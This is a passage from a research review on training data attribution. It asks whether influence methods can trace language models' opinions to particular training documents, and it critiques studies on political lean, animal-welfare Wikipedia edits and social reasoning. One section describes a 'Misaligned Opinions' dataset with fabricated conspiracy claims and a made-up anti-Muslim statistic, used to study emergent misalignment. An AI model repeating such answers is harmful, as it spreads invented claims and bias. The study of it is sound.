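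Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other pattern by only 0.3. One influential sentence for a pattern involving reflexives and relative clauses was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive but no relative clause. So at least in grammar, a high-scoring sentence that lacks the property is not necessarily a mistake.

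The largest drops in accuracy came mostly in patterns the models had barely learned, including one where they started at 31%, worse than guessing. Dai and colleagues warn that the scores do not predict how large a drop will be. The experiment supports using influence scores to choose a large group of documents, but it did not test whether any single sentence mattered.

### Why the formula and retraining can disagree

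Influence functions match retraining well in simple models with one best solution and often badly in neural networks. Some researchers concluded that the estimates were fragile and unreliable. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch into five parts:

- *Starting point.* The formula describes a small change to the trained model, while retraining starts from random parameters and may reach a different solution.
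- *Damping.* The constant that researchers add to the curvature table works like a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters.
- *Unfinished training.* A new run may differ simply because it trained for longer.
- *Straight-line approximation.* The formula extrapolates from a slope.
- *Arithmetic.* Software only approximates the inverse of the curvature table.

The first three caused most of the mismatch. In most networks the last two were at least ten times smaller.

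Unfinished training can make a retraining test misleading, as the one-parameter model shows. Suppose its developers stop training at θ = 0.55, before it reaches 0.6. They then remove one document in favour of the policy and train a new model to the end, which gives θ = 59/99, or about 0.596. The increase comes from the longer training, not from removing the document. Applied at 0.55, the influence formula predicts that the removal lowers θ by about 0.005, which is a better estimate of the document's effect.

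Bae and colleagues therefore argue that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. Let θₛ be the parameters when training stopped. To remove document *d* from a corpus of *n* documents, the function finds the θ that minimises

(1/*n*) Σ *D*ᵢ(θ) − (1/*n*) *L*(*d*, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The middle term rewards the model for fitting *d* less well. The last one, whose strength is λ, keeps the parameters close to where they were. *D*ᵢ keeps the model's prediction *u* for document *i* close to *uₛ*, its prediction when training stopped:

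*D*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ(*u*) − *L*ᵢ(*uₛ*) − *L*ᵢ′(*uₛ*)(*u* − *uₛ*)

If the developers stopped training early, the loss would still pull on the parameters, and subtracting the slope term cancels that pull. *D*ᵢ is never negative and is zero when the prediction is unchanged, so θₛ still counts as a minimum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, presents this version because the original performs poorly in practice. Grosse and colleagues had already adopted this version for their large language models.

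The reply makes the mathematics valid, but a score then describes a small change to the finished model, not a model trained without the document. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that ranking documents by these scores can still be useful for retraining, but this has to be checked for each kind of behaviour.

#### Following the training run

Methods that work backward through the training run, such as MAGIC, do not assume that training reached a minimum. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a group of these methods against an exact replay of training that left one example out of one step. Most such methods assume plain gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the slope. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which also carries over part of earlier steps and scales the step for each parameter separately.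 Deng and colleagues derived a version that accounts for these differences.

The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects, where 1 means a method put the examples in the right order. The learning rate controls how far the parameters move in each step.

| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
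| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction data | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction data | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Small image classifier | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Small image classifier | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |

Correcting the rule improved the estimates everywhere, but they still got much worse at higher learning rates. They also got worse for examples that came early in training, because each later step adds a small error. This is discouraging for pretraining, where a run takes many thousands of steps and almost all of them come after a document seen on the first day.

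#### Different runs on the same documents

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that, because chance affects every training run, researchers should ask how a document changes the distribution of models that training could produce.

Their examples show why the average is not enough. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another barely changed the average but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Similarly, removing a column from a language model's training data could leave the average at 60 replies in 100 expressing an opinion, while individual models ranged from 40 to 80. A score based on the average would give the column little influence, even though it had kept the models' views consistent.

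In the same study, Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend influence functions by showing that the formula can be derived as an approximation to following a long training run, without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point. This is a better reason to expect the formula to work in neural networks than the original derivation gave, but it doesn't show how well the low-compute approximations used for large models work.

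#### Groups of documents

Adding up single-document scores also misses interactions within a group. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of examples that measures how much their effects on the result overlap or reinforce each other. The added term brought predictions substantially closer to the results of retraining in all six settings tested, but the models were small ones such as image classifiers.

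They also used the method to choose instruction data for Llama 3.1 8B, where it beat earlier methods on five of seven tasks. In that experiment, selecting data by ordinary influence scores did worse than selecting it at random. A pairwise correction may be especially useful for tracing opinions, since many documents make the same argument. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size, so a group of 60,000 documents has 1.8 billion pairs.

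### Different methods name different documents

When retraining is too expensive, agreement between several methods on which documents mattered would be some reassurance. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, similarity of meaning as measured by a separate model, and shared words. For each model, they scored 1,000 random training documents with every method.

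Methods from different families ranked the documents very differently. The correlation between gradient methods and methods based on similarity of meaning was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also measured how often one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. Only pairs of methods from the same family were consistently above 75%. Across families, only word-matching methods paired with similarity-of-meaning methods were above 65%.

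The study did no retraining, so it does not show which family of methods is right. Most documents in a random sample also have little influence on any given answer, and methods may agree more about the few that matter. Even so, a person who wants to blame a particular newspaper for a chatbot's politics could try several methods and report the one that ranks it highest. Schoenegger and Roth warn about this kind of misuse.

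Even within one family, small choices can change the result. The usual loss multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. If the model already predicts "Warsaw" with 99% confidence, the word that states the fact contributes almost nothing to the document's score. Yu and colleagues used a loss without this factor, and in one example the right document moved from 582nd place out of 1,000 to first. On a separate set of facts, the change improved retraining results by up to 4.9 times.

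### Deleting and rewriting fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat, and it teaches habits, such as declining to answer, that are closer to opinions than grammar is. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that made four models most and least likely to admit that a question has no known answer. The researchers took 2.5% of the data at each extreme and either deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote the answers while keeping the questions.

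Influence scores are supposed to predict the effects of deleting or doubling training examples, but these effects were weak and unstable, and some went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the same examples changed the models' behaviour much more, in the intended direction, and usually more than rewriting random examples did.

A further test with OLMo 2 7B on refusing harmful requests gave the same pattern. The model's safety score on the HarmBench benchmark was 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal most lowered the score to 0.825, and so did deleting those that supposedly discouraged refusal most. Rewriting the answers in the encouraging group to comply with the requests lowered the score to 0.416, but rewriting random examples also lowered it, to 0.631. On another benchmark, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as far as rewriting the selected ones (to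 0.346 against 0.334).

The scores therefore helped find examples that are good places to teach a new behaviour. The deletion results give little evidence that the scores also found the examples that taught the model its existing behaviour.

#### A direct test on political lean

The closest test on opinions is Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They fine-tuned the checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B that Ai2 saved after midtraining, using about 25,000 examples, 1% of the SFT data. They studied seven behaviours, including a liberal lean, answers friendly to the Chinese government and a habit of presenting both sides. For each behaviour they asked 100 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies.

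Researchers ranked a model's fine-tuning examples by their contribution to each behaviour. They tried EK-FAC, classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, and a language model that read every example. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and fine-tuned again. For the political behaviours, this generally worked no better than removing random examples. Refusal was the only behaviour they could reliably filter out, and it returned when they added the removed refusal examples to fine-tuning data that otherwise contained only coding problems.

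Rosser and Lee checked that their methods could work when the source was separable. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Without filtering, 18.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. After they removed 6,000 examples, the figure depended on how they had chosen them:

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Share that were bad advice | Misaligned answers |
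|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Classifier on internal activity | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC, the only influence function in the comparison, barely beat random removal even here. The language model's success shows that filtering can work when the responsible examples share a recognisable feature.

Political lean had no such examples. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems also showed the liberal lean. Rosser and Lee suspect that the midtrained model had already learned several assistant-like characters, and that almost any fine-tuning brings out one whose traits include that lean. This is plausible because midtraining had included instruction data. They reran the removal test from the checkpoint before midtraining, but only for two behaviours, neither of which was a political lean. Filtering worked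 somewhat better, but still less well than they had expected.

The experiment was small. It used a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a limited set of added parameters, and the resulting model gave usable answers only about half the time. It tested only fine-tuning data, so it cannot rule out that particular pretraining documents produced the lean.

### What this means for opinions

Most of this evidence concerns grammar, facts and habits that models learn in fine-tuning, so applying it to opinions is an inference. Of these tests, only Rosser and Lee's experiment measured a political stance.

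The inference depends mainly on two conditions that Sindlinger and colleagues set for their properties. It must be possible to filter the property out of the corpus, and the property must come from particular training examples. A stance on immigration doesn't meet either condition well. An article about wages or crime may push a model toward favoring restriction without mentioning the policy, and the stance depends on the balance between documents on both sides. Even for facts, where the conditions looked reasonable, most of the model's factual knowledge remained after the filtering.

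Influence methods should therefore be worse at finding a short list of source documents for opinions than for facts. They may work better for large groups of documents. Dai and colleagues found that 2.5% of a corpus could strongly affect how a model handled a grammatical pattern, even though no sentence in that 2.5% contained the pattern, and something similar may be true of political text. But a researcher could also form a group with less computation by labelling documents for or against restriction. In Rosser and Lee's test with financial advice, a language model that simply read the examples chose far better than EK-FAC.

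To show that influence scores add anything for opinions, researchers would need to retrain a model without the documents the scores select, retrain it separately without an equally large group selected by label, and compare both with random removal. They would need to repeat the runs from several random starts and test the models on immigration questions with wordings not used in the scoring. The models in these studies are small enough to make this practical.

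## Influence methods applied to values and social judgement

Researchers have rarely used influence methods to trace anything close to an opinion, and the most direct attempt concerns animal welfare. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a small group of volunteers, add sourced material about the treatment of animals to Wikipedia articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. Brazilek and colleagues collected 125 of the group's edits to 115 articles and tested whether they influence how language models handle the subject. They conclude that the edits do have an influence and have already shaped commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude. All three authors disclose ties to animal welfare research organisations, and one, Alexa Gnauck, lists the Pro-Animal Wikipedians as her affiliation.

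### Tests of the Wikipedia edits

For a test with TrackStar, Brazilek and colleagues took 36 pairs of sections from 31 of the articles. In each pair, one section was an edit about animal welfare, and the other was from the same article but covered a different topic, such as the company's history or its store locations. TrackStar ranked the 72 sections for each of 170 queries, using Llama 3.1 8B. Eighty queries were about welfare, such as "Supermarket E cage free eggs", and 90 were about other topics involving the same companies and politicians, such as how many stores a supermarket has.

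Half of the sections were edits, so edits would fill about half of the top places in a ranking that did not depend on the subject. The table gives the share they actually filled.

| Queries | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 68.0% | 66.6% | 63.7% |
| Other questions about the same names | 51.7% | 49.4% | 48.3% |

In a test with MAGIC, Llama 3.2 1B was fine-tuned on 236 short texts, 118 from the edits and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. MAGIC estimated how much each text affected the model's loss on the queries, and the test was repeated with five random orderings of the texts. For the welfare queries, the ten most influential texts all came from the edits in every run. For the other queries, four to six of the top ten did.

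They also checked MAGIC's predictions by leaving out five groups of texts in each run. The predictions ranked the groups correctly every time, which would happen by chance only once in 120 tries. MAGIC therefore seems to have described this small training run well.

Finally, they fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the 118 edits and another on the 118 random passages, and measured each copy's perplexity on both sets. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 8.4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 8.4 equally likely tokens.

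| Model | Perplexity on welfare edits | Perplexity on random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| After fine-tuning on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| After fine-tuning on the random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Brazilek and colleagues compare 8.4 with 12.4 and report a 32% improvement. The improvement over the model before fine-tuning is 29%. In their abstract, they describe the welfare text as held out, meaning that the model had not trained on it, but according to their methods, each copy predicted the same two sets of passages used for fine-tuning. Almost any text becomes easier for a model to predict after the model has trained on it, and the random passages did too.

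### Why topic can look like stance

All these rankings covered only texts that Brazilek and colleagues had chosen. In a real corpus, the edits would be ranked against billions of other documents.

Brazilek and colleagues estimate that the edits' effect is only two to five times weaker in a commercial model than in their experiment, because developers usually give Wikipedia extra weight and because news reports and press releases repeat the same facts. This estimate compares the sizes of pretraining runs, but they measured the effect in a fine-tuning run where each edit was one of 236 texts. OLMo 2 32B had 3.08 billion pretraining documents, so one document's share was about 13 million times smaller. Even if Wikipedia were counted nine times, the share would be more than a million times smaller. The repetition in news reports also weakens the case that the edits matter, because a model trained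 without the edits would still have learned about the same cage-free egg pledges from other pages.

TrackStar can score any text, even text written after training ended, so its result could occur even if the model never trained on the edits. Outsiders also cannot check which versions of the articles were in Llama's unpublished pretraining data.

A more basic problem is that the edits differ from the comparison texts in topic as well as in stance. An edit about cage-free eggs shares its subject and many of its words with a query about cage-free eggs, but so would an egg producer's press release defending cages. The unrelated queries do rule out that the edits rank high merely because they are longer or better written. They don't show whether the method responds to the edits' sympathy for animals or only to their subject. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they would need welfare text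 by other writers as a control. They also did not compare their methods with keyword search, which would probably rank the edits high too.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the problem can be. Suppose that, for a pro-welfare answer, any text about farm animals scores 1.00 for its subject, plus 0.02 if it takes the pro-welfare side or minus 0.02 if it takes the opposite side. A random Wikipedia passage scores 0, and the random order of training adds an error of about 0.05 to each score. A pro-welfare edit would then score higher than a random passage practically every time, but higher than the egg producer's press release only about 71% of the time. A comparison with random passages would give a clear result even though stance barely affected the scores.

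The example queries that Brazilek and colleagues list are questions and search phrases without answers, so the scores seem to measure how much a text helps the model predict the words of a question about animal welfare. A model can get better at that without changing its views.

The edits that ranked high in several runs contained specific facts. One edit, which ranked in the top ten in four of the five runs, described a restaurant group's pledge to stop using eggs from caged hens and a charity's criticism of the group's slow progress. Scorecard ratings and short statements of a politician's position did not consistently rank near the top. This would be surprising if MAGIC measured influence on the model's stance, because a statement of position is the most explicit way to express a stance.

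### Matched passages

One of the researchers then designed a stricter experiment. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) built 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals. The passages in each pair describe the same situation but differ in one of ten features, such as whether they use moral terms. For example, one passage states that people have a "moral duty" to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts, and its partner states that there is a "protocol" for doing so.

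Brazilek and Dunn first tried MAGIC. As they enlarged the dataset from 100 pairs to 1,000, the estimated difference between the two versions shrank toward zero, and the features with the largest apparent effects changed sign between versions of the dataset. The checks on MAGIC's predictions, which had been perfect for the Wikipedia edits, also became unstable. They explain that two passages that differ in one feature have nearly identical gradients, so the random training order affects their scores more than the feature does. They think MAGIC worked on the Wikipedia edits because those texts differed in topic from the random passages.

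Brazilek and Dunn next fine-tuned models on each version and measured perplexity on welfare queries. Moral vocabulary and hedging (words such as "possibly") seemed to have strong effects, and the other eight features had none. But the passages with moral terms also contained more words about animal welfare, such as "cruelty". When they wrote new pairs in which both versions used nearly the same welfare words, the differences almost vanished. They concluded that the model had learned vocabulary rather than a stance. Vocabulary could also explain the whole gap between 8.4 and 12.4 in the Wikipedia study, which did not match vocabulary.

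### A test that holds vocabulary constant

Brazilek and Dunn then dropped attribution scores and measured stance directly. They wrote 50 questions or scenarios about animals, each with one answer that reaches a pro-welfare conclusion and another that acknowledges the concern for animals but concludes otherwise, for example that the costs of change are too high or that individuals should decide. The two answers share 94% of their welfare vocabulary on average.

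The preference score is the average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare answer minus that of the other answer, averaged over the 50 items. A positive score means the model favours the pro-welfare side. Averaging per token keeps longer answers from scoring lower merely because of their length.

They used two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy on 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 matching passages without it. They repeated this with five random seeds, producing 200 fine-tuned models. The effect in the table is the preference score of the first copy minus that of the second.

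| Feature of the training passages | Effect on Llama 3.2 1B | Effect on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events in the present | +0.069 | +0.069 |
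| First-person perspective | +0.003 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Nine of the ten features had a significant effect on Llama, and six did on Mistral. A standard correction for running ten tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. All nine Llama results would still be significant after this correction, but only two or three of the six Mistral results would. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that models pick up a position from text that asserts it, but not from text that describes a scene. They advise writers who care about animals to assert their position.

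The evidence does not fully support this advice. Certainty had the strongest effect on Llama, but the certain passages often take no position on animals. In the ventilation shaft example, the certain version states that sensors have confirmed an animal's presence, while the uncertain version states that they suggest it. Hedging is nearly the opposite of certainty, so the two results are not independent.

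A difference in style might explain both. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that their pro-welfare answers tend to be more declarative, while the alternatives contain more concessions. A model fine-tuned on confident sentences may favour the more confident answer whatever its conclusion. They could test this by rewriting the answers so that the pro-welfare answer is the more hesitant one in half of the items.

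Most of the fine-tuning on Llama also weakened the stance it was supposed to strengthen. Before fine-tuning, both models already preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 items, with preference scores of 0.774 for Llama and 0.594 for Mistral. Llama's score fell to 0.688 after fine-tuning on passages that expressed certainty and to 0.496 after fine-tuning on passages that expressed uncertainty, so the effect of 0.192 is the difference between two declines. Only passages with moral vocabulary, evaluative claims or severe harm raised Llama's score above its starting point. Most of Mistral's scores stayed near the starting point or rose slightly.

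The fine-tuning does not explain why the models initially favoured the pro-welfare answer. Since both are base models, the preference must have come from pretraining. Researchers would have to repeat the test on a fully open model to trace it.

### Social reasoning in OLMo 3

A Georgia Tech group did use a fully open model, though to study a skill rather than a stance. According to Ai2's article *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace* (2026), the team wants to map a model's behaviour to the kinds of training data that may have produced it. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) consider the scores of individual documents too noisy for this, so they average scores over large groups of documents.

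Matlin and colleagues began with the pretraining data of Olmo 3 7B, which contains about 1.26 billion documents after duplicates are removed. A classifier sorted most of these into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics, such as literature or politics, and 24 formats, such as news articles or customer support pages. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each group, 5.68 million in all, and used TrackStar to score each one against four sets of exam questions. SocialIQA tests understanding of how people are likely to feel or act in everyday situations, and ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning. The other two sets are parts of the MMLU exam, one testing knowledge of social science and the other knowledge of science and mathematics.

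Matlin and colleagues scored each group for an exam by averaging over the group's documents and the exam's questions, then expressed the score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average of all 576 groups. Across the groups, SocialIQA's scores correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with those for the other three exams, which correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Literature, social life and customer support pages scored high for SocialIQA, and technical documentation scored high for the other three.

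The group with the most extreme score combined literature with customer support, presumably pages such as a bookshop's help section. It scored 16 standard deviations above average for SocialIQA and well below average for the two MMLU exams.

An average of this kind measures the influence of a typical document in a group, not the group's total contribution to the model. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report on the study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, that the largest group in the corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a group with a high average could have contributed little in total. This would matter a great deal for opinions, since a fringe forum might have a high average influence on answers about immigration but supply far less text than ordinary news sites.

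#### Checking the scores by unlearning

Matlin and colleagues tested their scores with machine unlearning, which trains a finished model to get worse at predicting chosen documents while preserving its other abilities. This takes far less computation than pretraining a new model. For each topic and exam, they made the model unlearn the 200 highest-scoring documents and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from unlearning random documents on the same topic. With 24 topics and three random seeds, this gave 72 comparisons per exam.

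| Exam | Median extra accuracy lost with high-scoring documents (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social science | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores identified documents that mattered for SocialIQA, where the model's accuracy started at 80.3%, but there is little sign that they did so for the other exams. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage than unlearning the selected ones. The paper reports that the random and selected sets were the same size, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), a later summary from the same team, reports 1,000 random documents against 200 selected. If the later figure is right, the SocialIQA result is more convincing, because unlearning the smaller set did more damage.

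Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for retraining, because a model that has unlearned a document is not the same as one that never trained on it. Unlearning does some damage whichever documents researchers choose. When Matlin and colleagues had the model unlearn documents from across the corpus, its SocialIQA accuracy fell about as much as it did for many single topics. They caution that the test supports conclusions about groups of text but does not identify individual documents as causes.

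#### Moral questions and reading other minds

Matlin and colleagues also scored the documents against other tests, some of them closer to values. OLMo did poorly on several of these, and there is little for an attribution method to explain when a model is mostly guessing. On the justice questions in the ETHICS collection, OLMo was right 42.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. On the rest of ETHICS it was right 56.6% of the time.

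OLMo did better on MMLU questions about morality and the humanities (53.3%, against 25% for guessing), but the document groups with the highest scores are hard to interpret. Literature and customer support ranked highest, followed by industrial documentation and industrial data tables. Industrial documentation also ranked first for the MMLU social science exam, the usable ETHICS questions, and BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Industrial manuals may help with something all the exams share, such as reading formal text, since it seems unlikely that they taught the model morality. Matlin and colleagues treat these groups as broadly supportive, and ran no unlearning test on the moral questions.

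One unlearning experiment used ToMBench, which tests whether a model can work out what other people think and mean. Unlearning documents about social life lowered accuracy on hints, social blunders and similar tasks by about 24 percentage points compared with a control (confidence interval 11 to 38 points). Unlearning documents about science and technology lowered it by less than one point. Social life mattered most, as a person would expect, but TrackStar had ranked it only in the middle. Across the 24 topics, the influence scores had almost no correlation with the loss of accuracy.

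The project used about 37,000 hours on an NVIDIA data centre processor and scored less than half a percent of the documents in the corpus. Its main exams all have right answers, so a researcher tracing an opinion in the same way would need pairs of opposing answers instead.

### Scoring documents against a concept

An influence score for a single answer tends to favour documents that resemble its wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, try to avoid this by replacing the answer with a concept inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, for example by averaging the activations for replies that show the trait and subtracting the average for replies that don't. The trait's strength in a new reply *x* is then

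*f* = *v* · *a*(*x*)

where *v* is the direction and *a*(*x*) are the activations. Putting this *f* into the usual influence formula in place of an answer's log-probability gives an estimate of how much each training document strengthened the trait.

In one example, Kowal and colleagues compared ordinary influence functions with Concept Influence on a fine-tuned model's answer to a question about revenge. The answer recommended an illegal weapon and mentioned identity checks and privacy in passing. They grouped the training examples by theme. Ordinary influence functions ranked themes such as legal terms, tax relief and food highest, while Concept Influence ranked themes such as slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest.

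They also tested two faster methods that don't use gradients. *Projection difference* subtracts the activations for the answer the model would have given from those for the training answer, and measures how far the result points along *v*. *Vector filter* measures only the training answer's activations along *v*. The table gives the time each method needed to score 1,000 examples, excluding the curvature calculation that the two slower methods also need.

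| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

Vector filter can give a high score to an example that repeats what the model would have written anyway, although training on such an example changes little. Of the methods in the table, only the two based on gradients estimate what would happen if an example had more or less weight in training.

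#### The "Misaligned Opinions" data

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained insecure code, dangerous medical advice, wrong solutions to school math problems, and political opinions. Narrow training of this kind can make a model behave badly on other subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment.

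The "Misaligned Opinions" dataset consists of survey questions on politics. One asks whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. In the harmless answer, the assistant says it has no personal opinions and describes several views. In the harmful answer, it cites invented leaked documents about a German plan to dominate Europe. In another harmful answer, the assistant makes up a statistic about Muslims and calls for restrictions on Muslim immigration.

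The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset, scored all the examples, removed those with the highest scores and fine-tuned again. A language model then rated the new model's replies from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user). Removing high-scoring examples lowered Qwen's "evil" score on every dataset, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% of examples could produce a worse model than training on the whole mixture. The fast methods did well when the training data covered subjects similar to those in the test questions, but vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data.

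These results are weaker evidence about political opinions than the dataset's name suggests. Kowal and colleagues scored malice and flattery, not positions on Germany or immigration. The two halves of the dataset are also easy to tell apart, because one contains refusals to give an opinion and the other contains extreme opinions supported by invented evidence. A method could separate them perfectly and still be unable to distinguish ordinary arguments for and against restricting immigration.

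A more realistic test used OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, of which roughly 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. The harm was small to begin with, but the result suggests that the approach can work on data not designed for the experiment.

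To use Concept Influence on a stance, a researcher would need a direction for the stance itself. A direction found by comparing answers about immigration with answers about other subjects would mostly represent the topic, and the researcher would repeat the mistake in the Wikipedia study. Comparing matched answers for and against restricting immigration should cancel most of the topic, if the answers are equally confident and use similar vocabulary.

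Even a good direction may not help if the stance did not come from a distinct set of documents. That may be why Rosser and Lee could not filter out a political lean.

### Political stances and full pretraining corpora

Nobody seems to have published a study that runs influence functions over a full pretraining corpus to trace a political stance. Chang and colleagues searched a whole corpus, but they were looking for the sources of factual answers. Ceron and colleagues studied political stances and pretraining data together, but they labelled samples of documents and did not estimate any document's influence. Rosser and Lee used influence functions to study political lean, but only with fine-tuning data.

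Such a study would be expensive but possible for a large laboratory. The compressed gradients that Chang and colleagues stored took up 87 terabytes for 160 billion tokens. At the same rate, an index of the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 would take up about 3,200 terabytes. Researchers could then use that index for hundreds of questions about welfare, policing and immigration.

The greater difficulty is that the signal may be too weak to detect. MAGIC could not reliably detect a difference between matched passages even in fine-tuning runs of at most a few thousand texts, and each document would be a far smaller share of the data in pretraining. Brazilek and Dunn doubt that any attribution method within an academic budget can currently show whether the effects they found carry over to pretraining on trillions of tokens. Averaging scores over large groups of documents would reduce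 the noise, as Matlin and colleagues found. However, the groups would have to separate documents that support a policy from those that oppose it, because a group such as "politics, news articles" contains both.

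## Experiments that change the training data

Influence scores estimate how a model would behave if its training data were different. Researchers can also measure this directly by changing the data and training again. For example, two training runs might be identical except that one leaves out the columns calling for lower immigration. If the models' answers differ by more than chance would explain, leaving out the columns caused the difference. This conclusion doesn't depend on slopes or curvature, or on knowing why the columns had an effect.

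These experiments depend on keeping everything else the same. Biderman and colleagues point out that models trained on two different corpora would differ in many possible causes at once, and that even the order of the documents may affect how biased a model becomes. When researchers remove text, whatever training data takes its place is also part of the change being tested.

Pretraining one Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters took about 33,500 processor-hours, so most researchers alter only the last part of training or use small models.

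### Training a finished model on more text

Continued pretraining, in which a finished model goes on learning to predict the next word in new documents, needs the least computing of these designs. It can show whether a certain kind of text can move a model's stance, and in which direction, but not where the original stance came from, because the original training data stays the same. It is also a poor guide to how much the same text would matter as a tiny share of an ordinary corpus.

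Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) applied this design to politics in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They further trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a 2019 Facebook model that fills in missing words, on six collections of text. Three were news (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning) and three were Reddit posts (from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums). The Reddit collections were small, at 33 to 47 million tokens each.

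They then gave the models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, which scores economic and social views from −10 to 10. RoBERTa can't write an answer, so they had it fill in the blank in "I … with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "refute". GPT-2 wrote its answers, and another model judged whether each answer agreed with the statement.

Training on left-leaning text generally moved the models toward the left and liberal side, and training on right-leaning text moved them the other way. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03, a shift of almost a third of the scale. Most shifts were much smaller.

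| Source of the extra text | Average change in RoBERTa's social score | Average change in its economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

These averages probably understate the movement. A shift of 6.0 for one of the three Reddit collections would by itself bring their average to 2.0, so shifts in opposite directions seem to have cancelled out.

Feng and colleagues also tried training on more text and for more passes, but no model came close to either end of the scale. When they split the collections into text from before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, most of the models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre.

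The shifts also affected performance on other tasks. Among the versions of RoBERTa trained on Reddit posts, the left-leaning one was slightly better at recognising hate speech against Black people (89.8% vs. 88.0%), and the right-leaning one was slightly better at recognising hate speech against white people (86.9% vs. 85.1%).

The direction of these results is convincing, but the effect sizes are hard to apply to current chatbots. Both models are old and small, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the Political Compass has vague statements and an unclear scoring method. Other researchers have since trained Llama 2 further on Chinese state news.

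### Replaying the end of a training run

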